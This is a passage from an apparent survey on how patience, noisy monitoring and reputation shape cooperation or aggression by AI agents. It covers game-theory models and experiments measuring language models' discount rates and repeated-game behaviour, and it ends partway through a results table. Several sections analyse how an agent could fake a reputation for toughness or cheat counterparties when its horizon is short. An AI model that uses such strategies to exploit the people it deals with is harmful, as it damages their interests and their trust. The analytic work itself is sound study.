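Partners who act often can still get some of the benefit of long periods by releasing information in batches. *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) analyses a game in which mutual cooperation pays each player 15 a round and cheating a cooperator pays 20. Each round, a public signal is bad with probability 1/4 if both cooperate and 1/2 otherwise. Because a bad signal is only twice as likely when someone cheats, false alarms reduce the most each player can average from 15 to 10 a round.

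Now suppose that the players see the signals only after every block of T rounds, and that cooperation breaks down, with some probability, only if all the signals in the block were bad. For very patient players, the loss from false alarms falls to 5/T, so with ten-round blocks each can average 14.5. This works because the players don't know during a block whether any signal has been good. If they saw each signal as it arrived, a single good one would rule out punishment and leave them free to cheat for the rest of the block.

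The patience this rule requires quickly becomes unrealistic. With rounds of 0.15 seconds and blocks of 20, players would need to expect their partnership to last more than 1,000 years. Evdokimov and Rahman therefore also consider a less lenient rule, under which cooperation may break down whenever more than half the signals in a long block are bad. This second rule brings players close to full cooperation at much more reasonable discount rates.

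#### Speeding up the signals as well

Noise also limits how impatient an agent can be and still be deterred from cheating. In the example with three complaints a year under cheating, even a rule that ends the partnership after any complaint deters cheating only if ρ is at most 1. It would not deter the AI agent with a ρ of 2.10.

Suppose the agent does three times as much business, so that its honest income, its gains from cheating and its complaints all triple. The highest ρ compatible with honesty rises from 1 to 3, and the agent now passes. Tripling the speed of everything, including signals, has exactly the same effect as dividing ρ by three. If the agent only reconsiders its conduct three times as often, and complaints arrive at the old rate, it still fails.

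An AI agent can make up for a short life by making many deals, provided that each deal leaves its own evidence. Partners learn far less from a single year-end rating covering a thousand deals than from the separate outcome of each deal.

### Sudden and gradual information

Incentives also depend on how information arrives. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, distinguish sudden events, such as an accident or a large client's decision to buy, from gradual signals, such as a market price that drifts continuously. A single sudden event can reveal a lot about what a player has been doing, while one small price movement reveals almost nothing.

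This makes punishment based on gradual signals wasteful when players act often. If periods become 100 times shorter, the gain from cheating in one period becomes 100 times smaller, and so does the extra risk of punishment needed to deter it. With sudden events, the risk of a false alarm per period also falls by a factor of 100, but with gradual signals it falls only by a factor of about 10. Since a year now contains 100 times as many periods, gradual signals produce about ten times as many false alarms per year. As periods shrink further, the losses from these false alarms grow without limit.

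Players can avoid this loss if they make transfers to each other instead of ending the relationship. Suppose a supplier whose quality appears to be slipping has to give its customer better terms for a while. If the suspicion is mistaken, the customer gains what the supplier loses, so their combined payoff doesn't fall. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that, when two lasting players act very frequently, they can usefully respond to sudden events with either breakdowns or transfers, but to gradual signals only with transfers. Transfers also require signals that indicate which side is at fault. In earlier work on two firms selling identical goods, they found that collusion is impossible when the firms see only a noisy market price, because the price falls in the same way whichever firm cheats.

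An agent that meets each counterparty only once cannot use transfers of this kind, because it has no future relationship in which to compensate the other side. For this case, Fudenberg and Levine found that when periods become very short, gradual signals whose average depends on the agent's conduct support no more trust than a single meeting would. Bad news that arrives suddenly can still support some trust.

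However, frequent observation is very effective if cheating makes results more erratic, and not just worse on average, because observers can estimate volatility accurately from a short stretch of data. A sufficiently patient agent can then sustain almost full cooperation. Fudenberg and Levine note that even a small effect of conduct on volatility can reverse the pessimistic result. A slowly falling average rating may therefore do little to discipline a fast agent that deals with strangers, while a single exposed fraud or a sudden increase in the spread of outcomes could do much more.

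### How people respond to noisy signals

People earn less from repeated games when the signals are noisier, but their earnings do not closely match the theory. In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, Aoyagi and Frechette (2009) found that participants earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and more than the maximum when there was a lot. The theory seems to overstate how much damage false alarms do among people.

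Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested directly whether players can be too fast to collude. Pairs of students acted as rival producers who each chose to sell three or four units. If one cheated, the expected price fell from 6 to 5, but random shocks moved the price by at least 1 about 44% of the time. Depending on the version, students could change their quantity every period, every two periods or every three. Given the payoffs, collusion could be an equilibrium only in the two-period version. With faster changes, players would too often mistake random price drops for cheating, and with slower changes, cheating would be too profitable.

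| Quantity fixed for | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Periods before first cheating, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One period** | 28% | 70% | 2.9 |
| **Two periods** | 24% | 74% | 5.9 |
| **Three periods** | 23% | 66% | 3.1 |

Without communication, speed made no significant difference. When pairs could chat for two minutes before each game, cooperation roughly tripled, and it lasted longest at the intermediate speed, as the theory predicts. Students in the fastest version were the most likely to discuss leniency, for instance by agreeing to blame a low price on the random shock, so they seem to have understood that reacting quickly to noisy prices was the main danger. Being able to talk still mattered much more than the speed of play.

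Evdokimov and Rahman found none of the predicted gain from delayed reports in their own experiment with 248 participants. In theory, delivering the signals in batches of 100 rounds allowed a pair to earn more than 29 of a possible 30 points a round, instead of at most 20. Participants actually cooperated about 10 percentage points less with delayed reports than with immediate ones. Most of this difference was already present in their opening choices, before any signal had arrived. Slowing the game from 0.15 seconds to one second per round had no significant effect.

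One possible explanation is that frequent feedback has benefits that the theory leaves out. Evdokimov and Rahman point to a nineteenth-century American railroad cartel that published weekly statistics so that its members could check on each other, even though the statistics were noisy and, in theory, delaying them would have worked better. These results come from people, who react slowly and may not calculate the harm false alarms do. Software agents that apply a fixed rule to every signal could behave more as the theory predicts, including in harmful ways.

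### Repetition without later meetings

All of these incentives depend on a future in which others can respond, but AI agents may be able to have the same incentives without one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a way to reproduce the incentives of a repeated game in a single meeting between two programs.

Before the agents act, a device simulates their encounter and shows both of them the result. If it runs just one simulation, only the real agents have watched one, so they know that their choices are final and both cheat. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation before acting, and the agents in that simulation may have watched another, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not run a further simulation, so the chain eventually stops. The deepest pair then acts first,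 and each pair above it acts after seeing everything that happened below. The real agents act last, and only their choices affect anyone's payoff.

An agent in this chain cannot tell whether it is real. If there is a 99% chance of a further simulation at each step, an agent about to choose should think it has a 1% chance of being real. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and agents cheat if they have seen any cheating below them. If an agent cheats and is real, it gets 5 instead of 3. If it is simulated, everyone above sees the cheating and cheats too, so the real agent gets 1 instead of 3. The expected gain from cheating is therefore 0.02, and the expected loss is 1.98.

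With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of a further simulation is at least one half, the same threshold as for the discount factor in the repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that any strategies give the same expected payoffs in the simulated chain as in an infinitely repeated game whose discount factor equals the chance of a further simulation. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last.

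Because all the extra rounds take place before the real decision, it does not matter whether the developer replaces the model the next day. An agent with no future business can have the incentives of a very patient one. No one needs a record of its past either, since the simulations show how the current program behaves. However, the agents must care about the real outcome even when they are simulated, and the program that acts must be the one the device simulated.

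The equivalence also means that simulation has the weaknesses of repeated games, including unfair equilibria. For example, one agent could threaten to cheat unless the other lets itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect such equilibria to matter less in practice, because people can choose whether to hand their decision to a program that the device can simulate, and would do so only if they expected to gain. If a limited computing budget caps the number of simulations and everyone knows the cap, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels, just as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

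The greatest practical difficulty is making a simulation that an agent cannot distinguish from reality. This is easy in simple cases. Suppose two donors each want to donate up to $100,000 to a charity, but only if the other donates too. Each could send a program to a trusted third party, who runs the simulations on an isolated computer and donates the amounts that the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they cannot tell which level they are on. If the agents instead had to make the payments through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build a convincing copy of the banks' systems. Most of the agents that now trade, send emails and buy things would be similarly difficult to simulate convincingly.

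## When patience rewards toughness instead of restraint

An agent that cares about its reputation wants whichever reputation benefits it most, which may not be a good one. If suppliers believe that a purchasing agent never improves on its first offer, they will accept worse terms from it. A patient agent may therefore bargain harshly now to get better terms for years.

### Trigger strategies and hidden types

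In the trigger-strategy models used so far, others cooperate with an agent until it cheats. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that "reputation" in these models is only a way of describing one equilibrium among many. The game ahead of a firm is the same as it was at the start, no matter how long the firm has worked hard, so its record gives customers no new reason to expect hard work.

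In hidden-type models, observers treat a player's record as evidence of what kind of player they face. It is probably a normal player, who weighs gains against losses, but there is a small chance it is a commitment type, who always follows one fixed course of action. Each time the player does what the commitment type would do, observers think that type a little more likely. A normal player can exploit this by imitating the commitment type.

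These models work even when everyone knows which round is the last. Mell (2011), in *Re-Thinking Reputation*, considers this their main advantage over models based on the folk theorem. But he objects that they assume observers know the player's whole history and draw every correct inference from it.

### The chain-store game

The classic hidden-type model is about aggression. A chain store has a branch in each of many towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. The chain can share the market with a rival that enters, or start a price war that hurts both. The table gives an example of the payoffs.

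| | Chain store | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 2 | 0 |
| **Rival enters, chain shares** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Rival enters, chain fights** | −1 | −0.5 |

The economist Reinhard Selten used backward induction to show that the chain can't scare off later rivals by fighting the first few. In the last town the chain has nobody left to scare, so it has no reason to fight there, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town. Economists call this the chain-store paradox because fighting early seems like the obvious strategy.

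*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolved the chain-store paradox by adding a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. With the payoffs above, a rival enters only if it thinks a price war is at most 50% likely. If it enters and the chain fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the chain enjoys fighting, because that type always fights. A probability can't double many times before it reaches 1. Even if rivals initially put the probability at one in a thousand, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain, since they know that a normal chain would fight to keep the suspicion alive. The chain collects its monopoly profit nearly everywhere and hardly ever has to fight.

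The rivals need not even have this suspicion. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that every rival can know the chain is normal, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

The price wars are worthwhile only if the chain is patient enough. If it fights, it loses 1 now but can earn 2 in every later town, whereas if it gives in, it earns nothing from then on. Over a long series of towns, fighting is worthwhile when 2δ/(1 − δ) > 1, or when the discount factor δ is above 1/3. If δ is lower, the normal chain gives in to the first rival that enters. The calculation has the same form as the one for the prisoner's dilemma, but here patience leads to aggression.

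*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) finds that a firm will pay more for a reputation as a fighter the longer its horizon and the higher its discount factor, δ. If the firm still has many towns to defend and rivals never enter when they are sure of a price war, the model implies that it will accept an immediate loss of up to δ/(1 − δ) times the extra profit from a monopoly in one town. This limit is 1 times the extra profit at δ = 0.5, 9 times at 0.9 and 99 times at 0.99.

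Some historical cases fit this pattern. Milgrom and Roberts mention British and American government studies from the early twentieth century, which found that shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors. They admit it is hard to tell whether the lines also meant to frighten off later entrants.

### How many rounds a reputation takes

In 1989, Fudenberg and Levine turned this reasoning into a general bound for a long-lived player who meets each counterparty only once. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate it with a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. Customers want the customised product only if they think high effort is more than 50% likely. When a customer chooses the customised product, the firm earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. When the customer chooses the standard product,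 the firm earns 0 from high effort and 1 from low effort. In a single meeting, the firm therefore chooses low effort, sells the standard product and earns 1.

Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm always makes a high effort, and the firm is in fact a normal one that decides to imitate this type.

1. A customer who buys the standard product must think high effort at most 50% likely.
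2. Later customers learn that the firm made a high effort anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the commitment type at least doubles.
3. After six such rounds, that probability is at least 64%. This alone makes high effort more than 50% likely, so every later customer buys the customised product.

At most six customers, not necessarily the first six, can therefore buy the standard product. The firm can always imitate the type, so in any equilibrium it averages at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.06 at δ = 0.9 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. Without the hidden type, a patient firm might earn anything between 1 and 2.

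More generally, observers may give the commitment type an initial probability μ and respond as the player wishes once they expect the commitment type's action with a probability above π. If so, they can hold out for at most ln μ / ln π rounds, which is 6.6 in the example, or six whole rounds. The table shows how the limit changes.

| Initial probability of the type | Respond above 50% | Respond above 60% | Respond above 90% |
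|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 3 rounds | 4 | 21 |
| **1%** | 6 | 9 | 43 |
| **0.1%** | 9 | 13 | 65 |

The limit depends more on how sure observers need to be than on how suspicious they are at first. Making the type a hundred times less likely only triples the limit in the first column, while raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% multiplies it by about seven.

The bound applies to whatever conduct the player would most like others to expect, fair or not. Suppose an agent divides 100 with a new counterparty each round, and the counterparty must decide whether to bind itself to demanding 80 before seeing whether the agent has done the same. The counterparty does best to stay flexible, and accept 20 if necessary, once it thinks the agent is more than 60% likely to bind itself. If counterparties initially think it 1% likely that the agent always binds itself, at most nine of them will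 bind themselves against an agent that does so every round. By always binding itself, the agent can therefore average at least 80δ⁹, which is more than the 50 from an even split when δ is above 0.95.

Under the trigger strategy described earlier, aggression in this game stopped being worthwhile at a discount factor of 1/2, because later counterparties bound themselves first and the offender gave in. That punishment fails against an agent that counterparties believe will never give in, and a counterparty that tries it gets nothing instead of 20.

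Since the bound is a number of rounds, a fast agent can build a reputation in very little time. At 1,000 deals a day, six rounds take about nine minutes, while a merchant who closes one deal a week needs six weeks. Kreps and Wilson found the same when they sped up the chain-store game and reduced the stakes of each round in proportion. The chain's remaining opportunities to show its toughness determined the outcome, so rivals stayed out until almost the last moment. Even an agent whose model will probably be replaced within months has time to build such a reputation, whether for fairness or for aggression.

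However, a deal counts as a round only if the next counterparty already knows how it ended. If counterparties share information once a month, the doubt in the example could last six months, or about 180,000 deals.

### Why noise slows reputations down and wears them out

Suppose customers see only whether the product turned out well, which happens two thirds of the time with high effort and one third of the time with low effort. Mailath and Samuelson measure what customers learn by the customers' prediction error, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what they see and the probability they gave it. While the firm imitates the commitment type, these errors total at most ln(1/μ), or 4.6 when μ is 1%. If customers see the firm's effort directly, each round of doubt adds at least 0.69 to the total. With the noisy outcomes, it may add only 0.057, so doubt could last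 an average of 81 rounds.

Noise nevertheless makes hidden types more important. Without them, the only equilibrium outcome of this noisy game is that the firm never makes an effort and earns 1, whereas a sufficiently patient firm earns nearly 2 when they are present. A little doubt about an agent's type can therefore support good conduct where trigger strategies cannot.

The reputation does not last, though. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, observers who see only noisy signs of a normal player's conduct eventually become almost certain that the player is normal. Mell explains that this happens because customers who are nearly convinced that the firm always works hard barely change their minds after a bad product, so the firm has less and less to lose by cutting its effort. When it does cut its effort, evidence against it accumulates. A false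 reputation for toughness wears out in the same way.

In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a patient firm can expect an average payoff above 1.75 and still be almost certain to end up making no effort. Both can be true because the collapse comes so late that it barely affects the firm's payoff as calculated at the start, though it does affect the customers who arrive later.

Independent evidence about an agent's type can prevent the agent from building a false reputation. Suppose that after every round the public also sees a signal of whether the firm is the normal or the commitment type, and that this signal doesn't depend on what the firm has just done. If the signal is right more than about 78% of the time, the guaranteed payoff disappears, even with perfect monitoring. Published safety tests of a model could have a similar effect if they reliably distinguish an agent that is tough or honest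 by nature from one that is pretending.

Reputations can survive noise if something renews the doubt about the firm's type, such as the possibility that another player has secretly replaced it. Short memories also help. In Mell's model, a college chooses how much effort to put into teaching, and each new student asks about just one of its last four years. Neglecting teaching for a year raises the college's payoff by 1 that year, but makes each of the next four students 25 percentage points more likely to be lazy, and each lazy student lowers the payoff by 2. The college therefore makes the effort if its discount factor is above 0.74, even though no one thinks it might be a commitment type. When students ask about more years, the college may alternate between building up its reputation and neglecting its teaching while the reputation lasts.

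### When both sides may be obstinate

The chain store does so well partly because its rivals have no reputation of their own. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single rival that can enter repeatedly and may be a type that always enters. Each side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will give up first, as in a game of chicken. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analysed the same kind of contest in bargaining and found that the outcome depends on the sides' relative patience.

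Suppose each side demands 80 out of 100 and has a 1% chance of being obstinate, which means it never gives in. A normal side can give in at any time and take the remaining 20. Each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5% for the patient side and 10% for the impatient one.

A side that waits for another day loses interest on the 20 it could have now. If the other side gives in, it gains 60. The impatient side is therefore willing to wait only if the patient side gives in at a rate of 10% × 20/60, or 3.3% a day. The patient side needs a rate of only 1.7% from its opponent. In general, if the sides demand shares αᵢ and αⱼ and have discount rates rᵢ and rⱼ, side j must give in at the rate

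λⱼ = rᵢ(1 − αⱼ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

So once a standoff begins, the patient side is more likely to give in on any given day. Oddly, this is why it usually wins. The more likely a normal player is to give in each day, the more obstinate a player looks by holding out. If neither side gave in at the start, the patient side would appear certain to be obstinate after 138 days, and the impatient side only after 276. A normal player has no reason to hold out against an opponent that is certain to be obstinate, so the impatient side has to give in earlier. In equilibrium, it gives in immediately with 90% probability. On average, the patient side gets 74 and the impatient side 20, and the rest is lost to delay.

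The impatient side gives in even more reliably when obstinate players are rarer. If each side has a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, the impatient side gives in immediately 99.9% of the time.

When the sides can choose among many demands, a moderate demand is stronger than an extreme one because the other side loses more by waiting. As obstinate types become very rare, side i's share approaches rⱼ/(rᵢ + rⱼ). In the example, the patient side gets about 67 and the impatient side 33. Equally patient sides split the 100 evenly and without delay, even though each could pretend to be obstinate.

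This result is more hopeful than that of the commitment race, but it depends on which stubborn types the players consider possible. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a variant in which stubborn players choose their opening demands and then stick to them. In that variant, almost any division can be an equilibrium.

The formula also implies that if both sides become more patient in the same proportion, their shares stay the same but any standoff lasts longer. Halving both discount rates, for example, halves the rates at which the sides give in. Patience helps a bargainer only if the other side is less patient. Suppose an AI agent has an effective discount rate of 2.10 a year, mostly because it is replaced often, and does not care what its successor would receive. It would yield to a person with a rate of 0.10 and get less than 5%.

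People do imitate obstinate bargainers. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014) had participants bargain without knowing whether their opponent was a person or a computer with a fixed demand. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, these participants made the computer's demand more often than did people who knew that all their opponents were human. But many still asked for an even split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts.

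### What decides the effect of patience

#### What observers reward

A patient agent builds whatever reputation others respond to most favourably. Patience therefore encourages high effort when customers reward it by buying the better product, and fighting when rivals respond to it by staying out. An agent that wants others to leave it alone would do best with a reputation for fighting only when someone attacks it. That reputation is hard to acquire if others can see that the agent fought but not whether anyone provoked it.

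*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that the outcome then depends on how much an agent loses by fighting. Suppose an agent detects correctly 90% of the time whether someone has attacked it. It earns 1 if it stays peaceful after seeing no attack, and 0.3 if it stays peaceful after seeing one. It would lose that 0.3 by fighting back. If it would lose more by fighting unprovoked, say 0.5, a patient agent can secure an average of about 0.9, as long as observers don't also suspect it of fighting equally often at random. Observers can infer that a normal agent keeping up a record of fights would fight only when it sees an attack.

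If the penalty for an unprovoked fight is only 0.2, a normal agent prefers to fight when nobody has attacked it. Its record then deters nobody, and when commitment types are rare, its payoff is only about 0.37, however patient it is. An agent that punishes bullies faces this problem whenever others can see the punishment but not the bullying.

#### Whether victims can leave

The chain store profits when it scares a rival out of the market, but a seller who scares away a customer loses a sale. Patience therefore encourages aggression most when the aggressor benefits from the victim leaving, or when the victim cannot leave.

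In bargaining, a good alternative can remove the reason to appear obstinate. Suppose two sides would split 100 evenly if neither could be obstinate, an obstinate player demands 80, and each side can get 30 elsewhere. A side convinced that its opponent was obstinate would leave rather than accept 20. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that a normal player then gains nothing by seeming obstinate, so the two sides agree on the even split at once. The effect is weaker if obstinate players may also make moderate demands that leave the other side more than 30. In an experiment that Fanning and Wolitzky report, such alternatives made participants imitate aggressive demands less often, but bargaining was no more efficient because people walked away too readily.

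The freedom to leave can also prevent good reputations from forming. If customers don't buy, they never find out how hard the firm would have worked. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which nobody ever buys from a firm, even though customers think it might be a type that always works hard.

Patience can make this problem worse. In a model by Ely and Välimäki that the survey also covers, clients worry that an expert, such as a doctor, may always recommend the most expensive treatment. An honest doctor who cares enough about future clients will avoid recommending that treatment even to those who need it. Clients foresee this, so they never hire a sufficiently patient doctor.

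#### Whether the opponent also has a future

The Fudenberg–Levine bound assumes that each counterparty cares only about the current round. A long-lived counterparty also cares about later rounds, so it may not respond as the agent wishes even when it expects the agent to be tough in this one. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, the counterparty customarily gives its best response only every other round and averages 9.5 a round. Giving its best response every round would earn it 10 a round if the agent did not punish it. But the counterparty thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will punish any departure from the custom by holding it to at most 1 a round from then on, which lowers its expected average to at most 9.1. It therefore keeps to the custom and never learns whether the agent would carry out the punishment, and the agent may earn little more than its minimax value.

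Harsh reputations are less vulnerable to this than helpful ones. If the agent's tough action already holds the counterparty to its minimax value, no later punishment can be worse. Price wars in the chain-store game meet this condition, as does the division of 100, where accepting 20 gives the counterparty exactly its minimax value. In such games, an agent much more patient than a lasting counterparty is still sure of nearly the payoff it would get by committing publicly, whereas the firm with the customised product has no such guarantee.

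The guarantee weakens when both sides are equally patient, because each can try to outlast the other, and they can't both get 80. They may settle on an even split, as equally patient bargainers do in Abreu and Gul's model, or on one of the unfair or wasteful outcomes that the folk theorem also allows.

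## How patient AI models are in experiments

Whether patience makes an AI agent fair or tough, the effect depends on how patient the agent is. Some researchers ask a language model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and estimate a discount rate from its answers. Others have models play repeated games and change the chance that the game continues. These games are more relevant to reputation because they show whether a model treats its partners worse when it has less future business to lose.

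### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Early experiments found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 simply took the earlier reward, while GPT-4 weighed the amounts but discounted later rewards considerably more than people do. Both were more patient in languages that mark the future only weakly, such as German and Mandarin.

Newer models look much more patient on a standard questionnaire. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave it to two sizes of the open model Qwen3, a Gemini model and a Claude model. Each of its 27 questions offers some money today or a larger amount later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. The answers give an estimate of k, the steepness of discounting, in the formula

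value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay).

Someone with a k of 0.25 would find $31 today and $85 in a week equally good.

| | k | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude** | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| **People (control group)** | 0.013 | 77 days |
| **People (heroin patients)** | 0.025 | 40 days |

The models discounted the future five to eight times less steeply than the human control group. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a range of three to eight times, which also covers Qwen3-4B's answers when it played a heroin patient.

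These models are patient only compared with people answering the same questions. With a k of 0.0016, a reward a year away loses 37% of its value, equivalent to a yearly discount rate of 58%. The rate in this formula falls as the delay grows, but it still averages 21% a year over ten years, about twice the 10% in the earlier examples.

The low rates also depend on how researchers ask. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the two Qwen3 models changed their answers. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018, which is seven times its questionnaire figure and higher than the human one. Qwen3-8B switched on only 8, with a median k of 0.057. Since the same models look more patient than people by one method and less patient by the other, the contrast with GPT-4 doesn't establish that models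 have become more patient.

Reasoning before answering did not make the Qwen3 models' choices more sensible. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in a week, partly because of possible inflation, and still chose it when the later amount rose to $620. When playing a heroin patient, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 instead of taking the same amount immediately, because waiting might help with impulse control. In one case, Qwen3-4B's reasoning favored taking $14 today, but its answer was "later".

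In general, though, reasoning seems to make models more consistent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reason before answering are more likely to satisfy basic axioms of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Even these models had only a limited representation of how money loses value over time.

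Discount rates are harder to estimate when a model makes a series of decisions. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used a job-search problem, in which a worker receives one wage offer at a time and either accepts it or waits for another. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, waiting pays nothing and an accepted job lasts forever. A worker with a discount factor of 0.9 should then hold out for about 63, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 for about 87. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's discount factor from the offers it accepts. Cook and colleagues found that the models' choices in this problem fitted such a calculation less consistently than their choices in simple games about sharing money, and that the preferences were more fragile. They tested only open-weight models,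 most of them small.

### Investments with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Each model answered 960 versions of the question. Most versions stated a time horizon, from one month to 50 years, within which the investment had to pay out. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the six-month option can pay out in time, so choosing the ten-year option is a mistake however patient the model is.

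The leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the six-month option in 95 to 100% of these cases. Qwen3-4B chose it in only 24%. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose it in 50% because it nearly always picked whichever option came first in the question.

Claude models chose the six-month option at almost every horizon below ten years and the ten-year option from ten years on. Working out which option can deliver in time would produce the same pattern, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues take it as a sign that the models apply a simple cut-off instead. Their better evidence is that the smaller Claude models began to choose according to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years, where both options can deliver.

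This part of the experiment tests whether a model respects a deadline. The versions without a deadline reveal more about patience, but only for models whose answers don't depend on the order of the options. The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year option without a deadline.

| | Ten-year option listed first | Ten-year option listed second |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 92% | 96% |
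| **GPT-5.4** | 83% | 92% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 23% | 100% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 17% | 94% |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly chose the second option, so averaging the two columns would misleadingly make them look moderately patient. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 do seem to favour the long term. GPT-5.4 chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 62.5% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 81% of the time. Both always chose the later sum when it was $300,000 or more.

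These choices fit the questionnaire surprisingly well. Someone with a k of 0.0016 would need about $106,000 in ten years to give up $20,000 in six months, so they should find $100,000 a close call and $300,000 an easy choice. Someone with the human control group's k of 0.013 would need about $287,000. On this evidence, the two models are more patient than people, at least about hypothetical investments. The evidence is thin, with only 32 questions for each sum. Results for one model also can't be assumed to hold for another, since even Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same developer, behave quite differently.

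Researchers can also shift a model's apparent patience by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activations as it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choice between short-term and long-term options mainly to the second half of the network, then steered the model. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one became 3.4 times higher. The opposite pattern made the model's open-ended answers focus on immediate problems. Stronger steering in either direction made its writing worse.

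Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model. If the method works on larger models, a developer could make the same model more patient for some customers than for others. A counterparty that had tested the model elsewhere would then not know how patient it was in the current deal.

### Games that may end sooner

A model's answers about money do not show how it will treat a partner. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this by running tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the example that introduced the game. Each tournament began with 24 agents, two each of twelve kinds. Ten kinds were fixed rules, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The other two were language models from Google and OpenAI.

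After each round, the match could end, with a probability that the models knew. They could also see all the earlier rounds of the match and were told to maximise their total score. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and then the more successful kinds of agent gained copies while the others lost them. The table gives the share of moves in which each model cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
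|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| **25%** | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| **75%** | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts for a self-interested player. It also became less forgiving when matches were likely to be shorter. When the chance of a match ending rose from 10% to 25%, the rate at which Gemini cooperated right after being cheated fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. Two older models showed a similar contrast. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63% of the time at a 10% chance of ending and 47% at 25%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at about 80%.

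GPT-4o mini appears to have become more cooperative as matches got shorter, but part of the increase could be an artefact of match length rather than a change in strategy. Three quarters of the matches in the last row had only one round, so a player that starts by cooperating rarely had a chance to retaliate. Against an opponent that always cheats, for example, tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round of each match. That is about 10% of its moves when matches last ten rounds on average, and 75% when they last 1.33.

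There are also signs of a real change. After cheating successfully, GPT-4o mini returned to cooperation 33% of the time in the 10% tournament and 56% of the time in the 25% tournament. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed between them as some kinds of agent died out. Gemini's fall to 2% is harder to explain this way, since it must have cheated at the start of nearly every match.

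The models also explained each move. In a sample from the tournament with the shortest matches, 146 of 148 explanations by Gemini mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of 10 by GPT-4o mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drove the decisions. The explanations fit the moves, but that doesn't prove the reasoning drove them, since Qwen3-4B could argue for one answer and then give the other.

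### A stated discount factor

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* varied the discount factor δ itself, in a game where agents depend on their reputations with strangers. In each round, two of nine agents meet, and the donor can give up 1 so that the recipient gains 5. No pair meets twice, but the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did. The donor becomes the recipient the next time it plays. A selfish donor should therefore give up 1 now to protect a gain of 5 in its next round if δ is at least 0.2, because 5δ is then at least 1.

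The table shows how often eight models donated at three discount factors, one of them below this threshold.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 (with reasoning)** | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 (without reasoning)** | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 50% | 62% | 60% |
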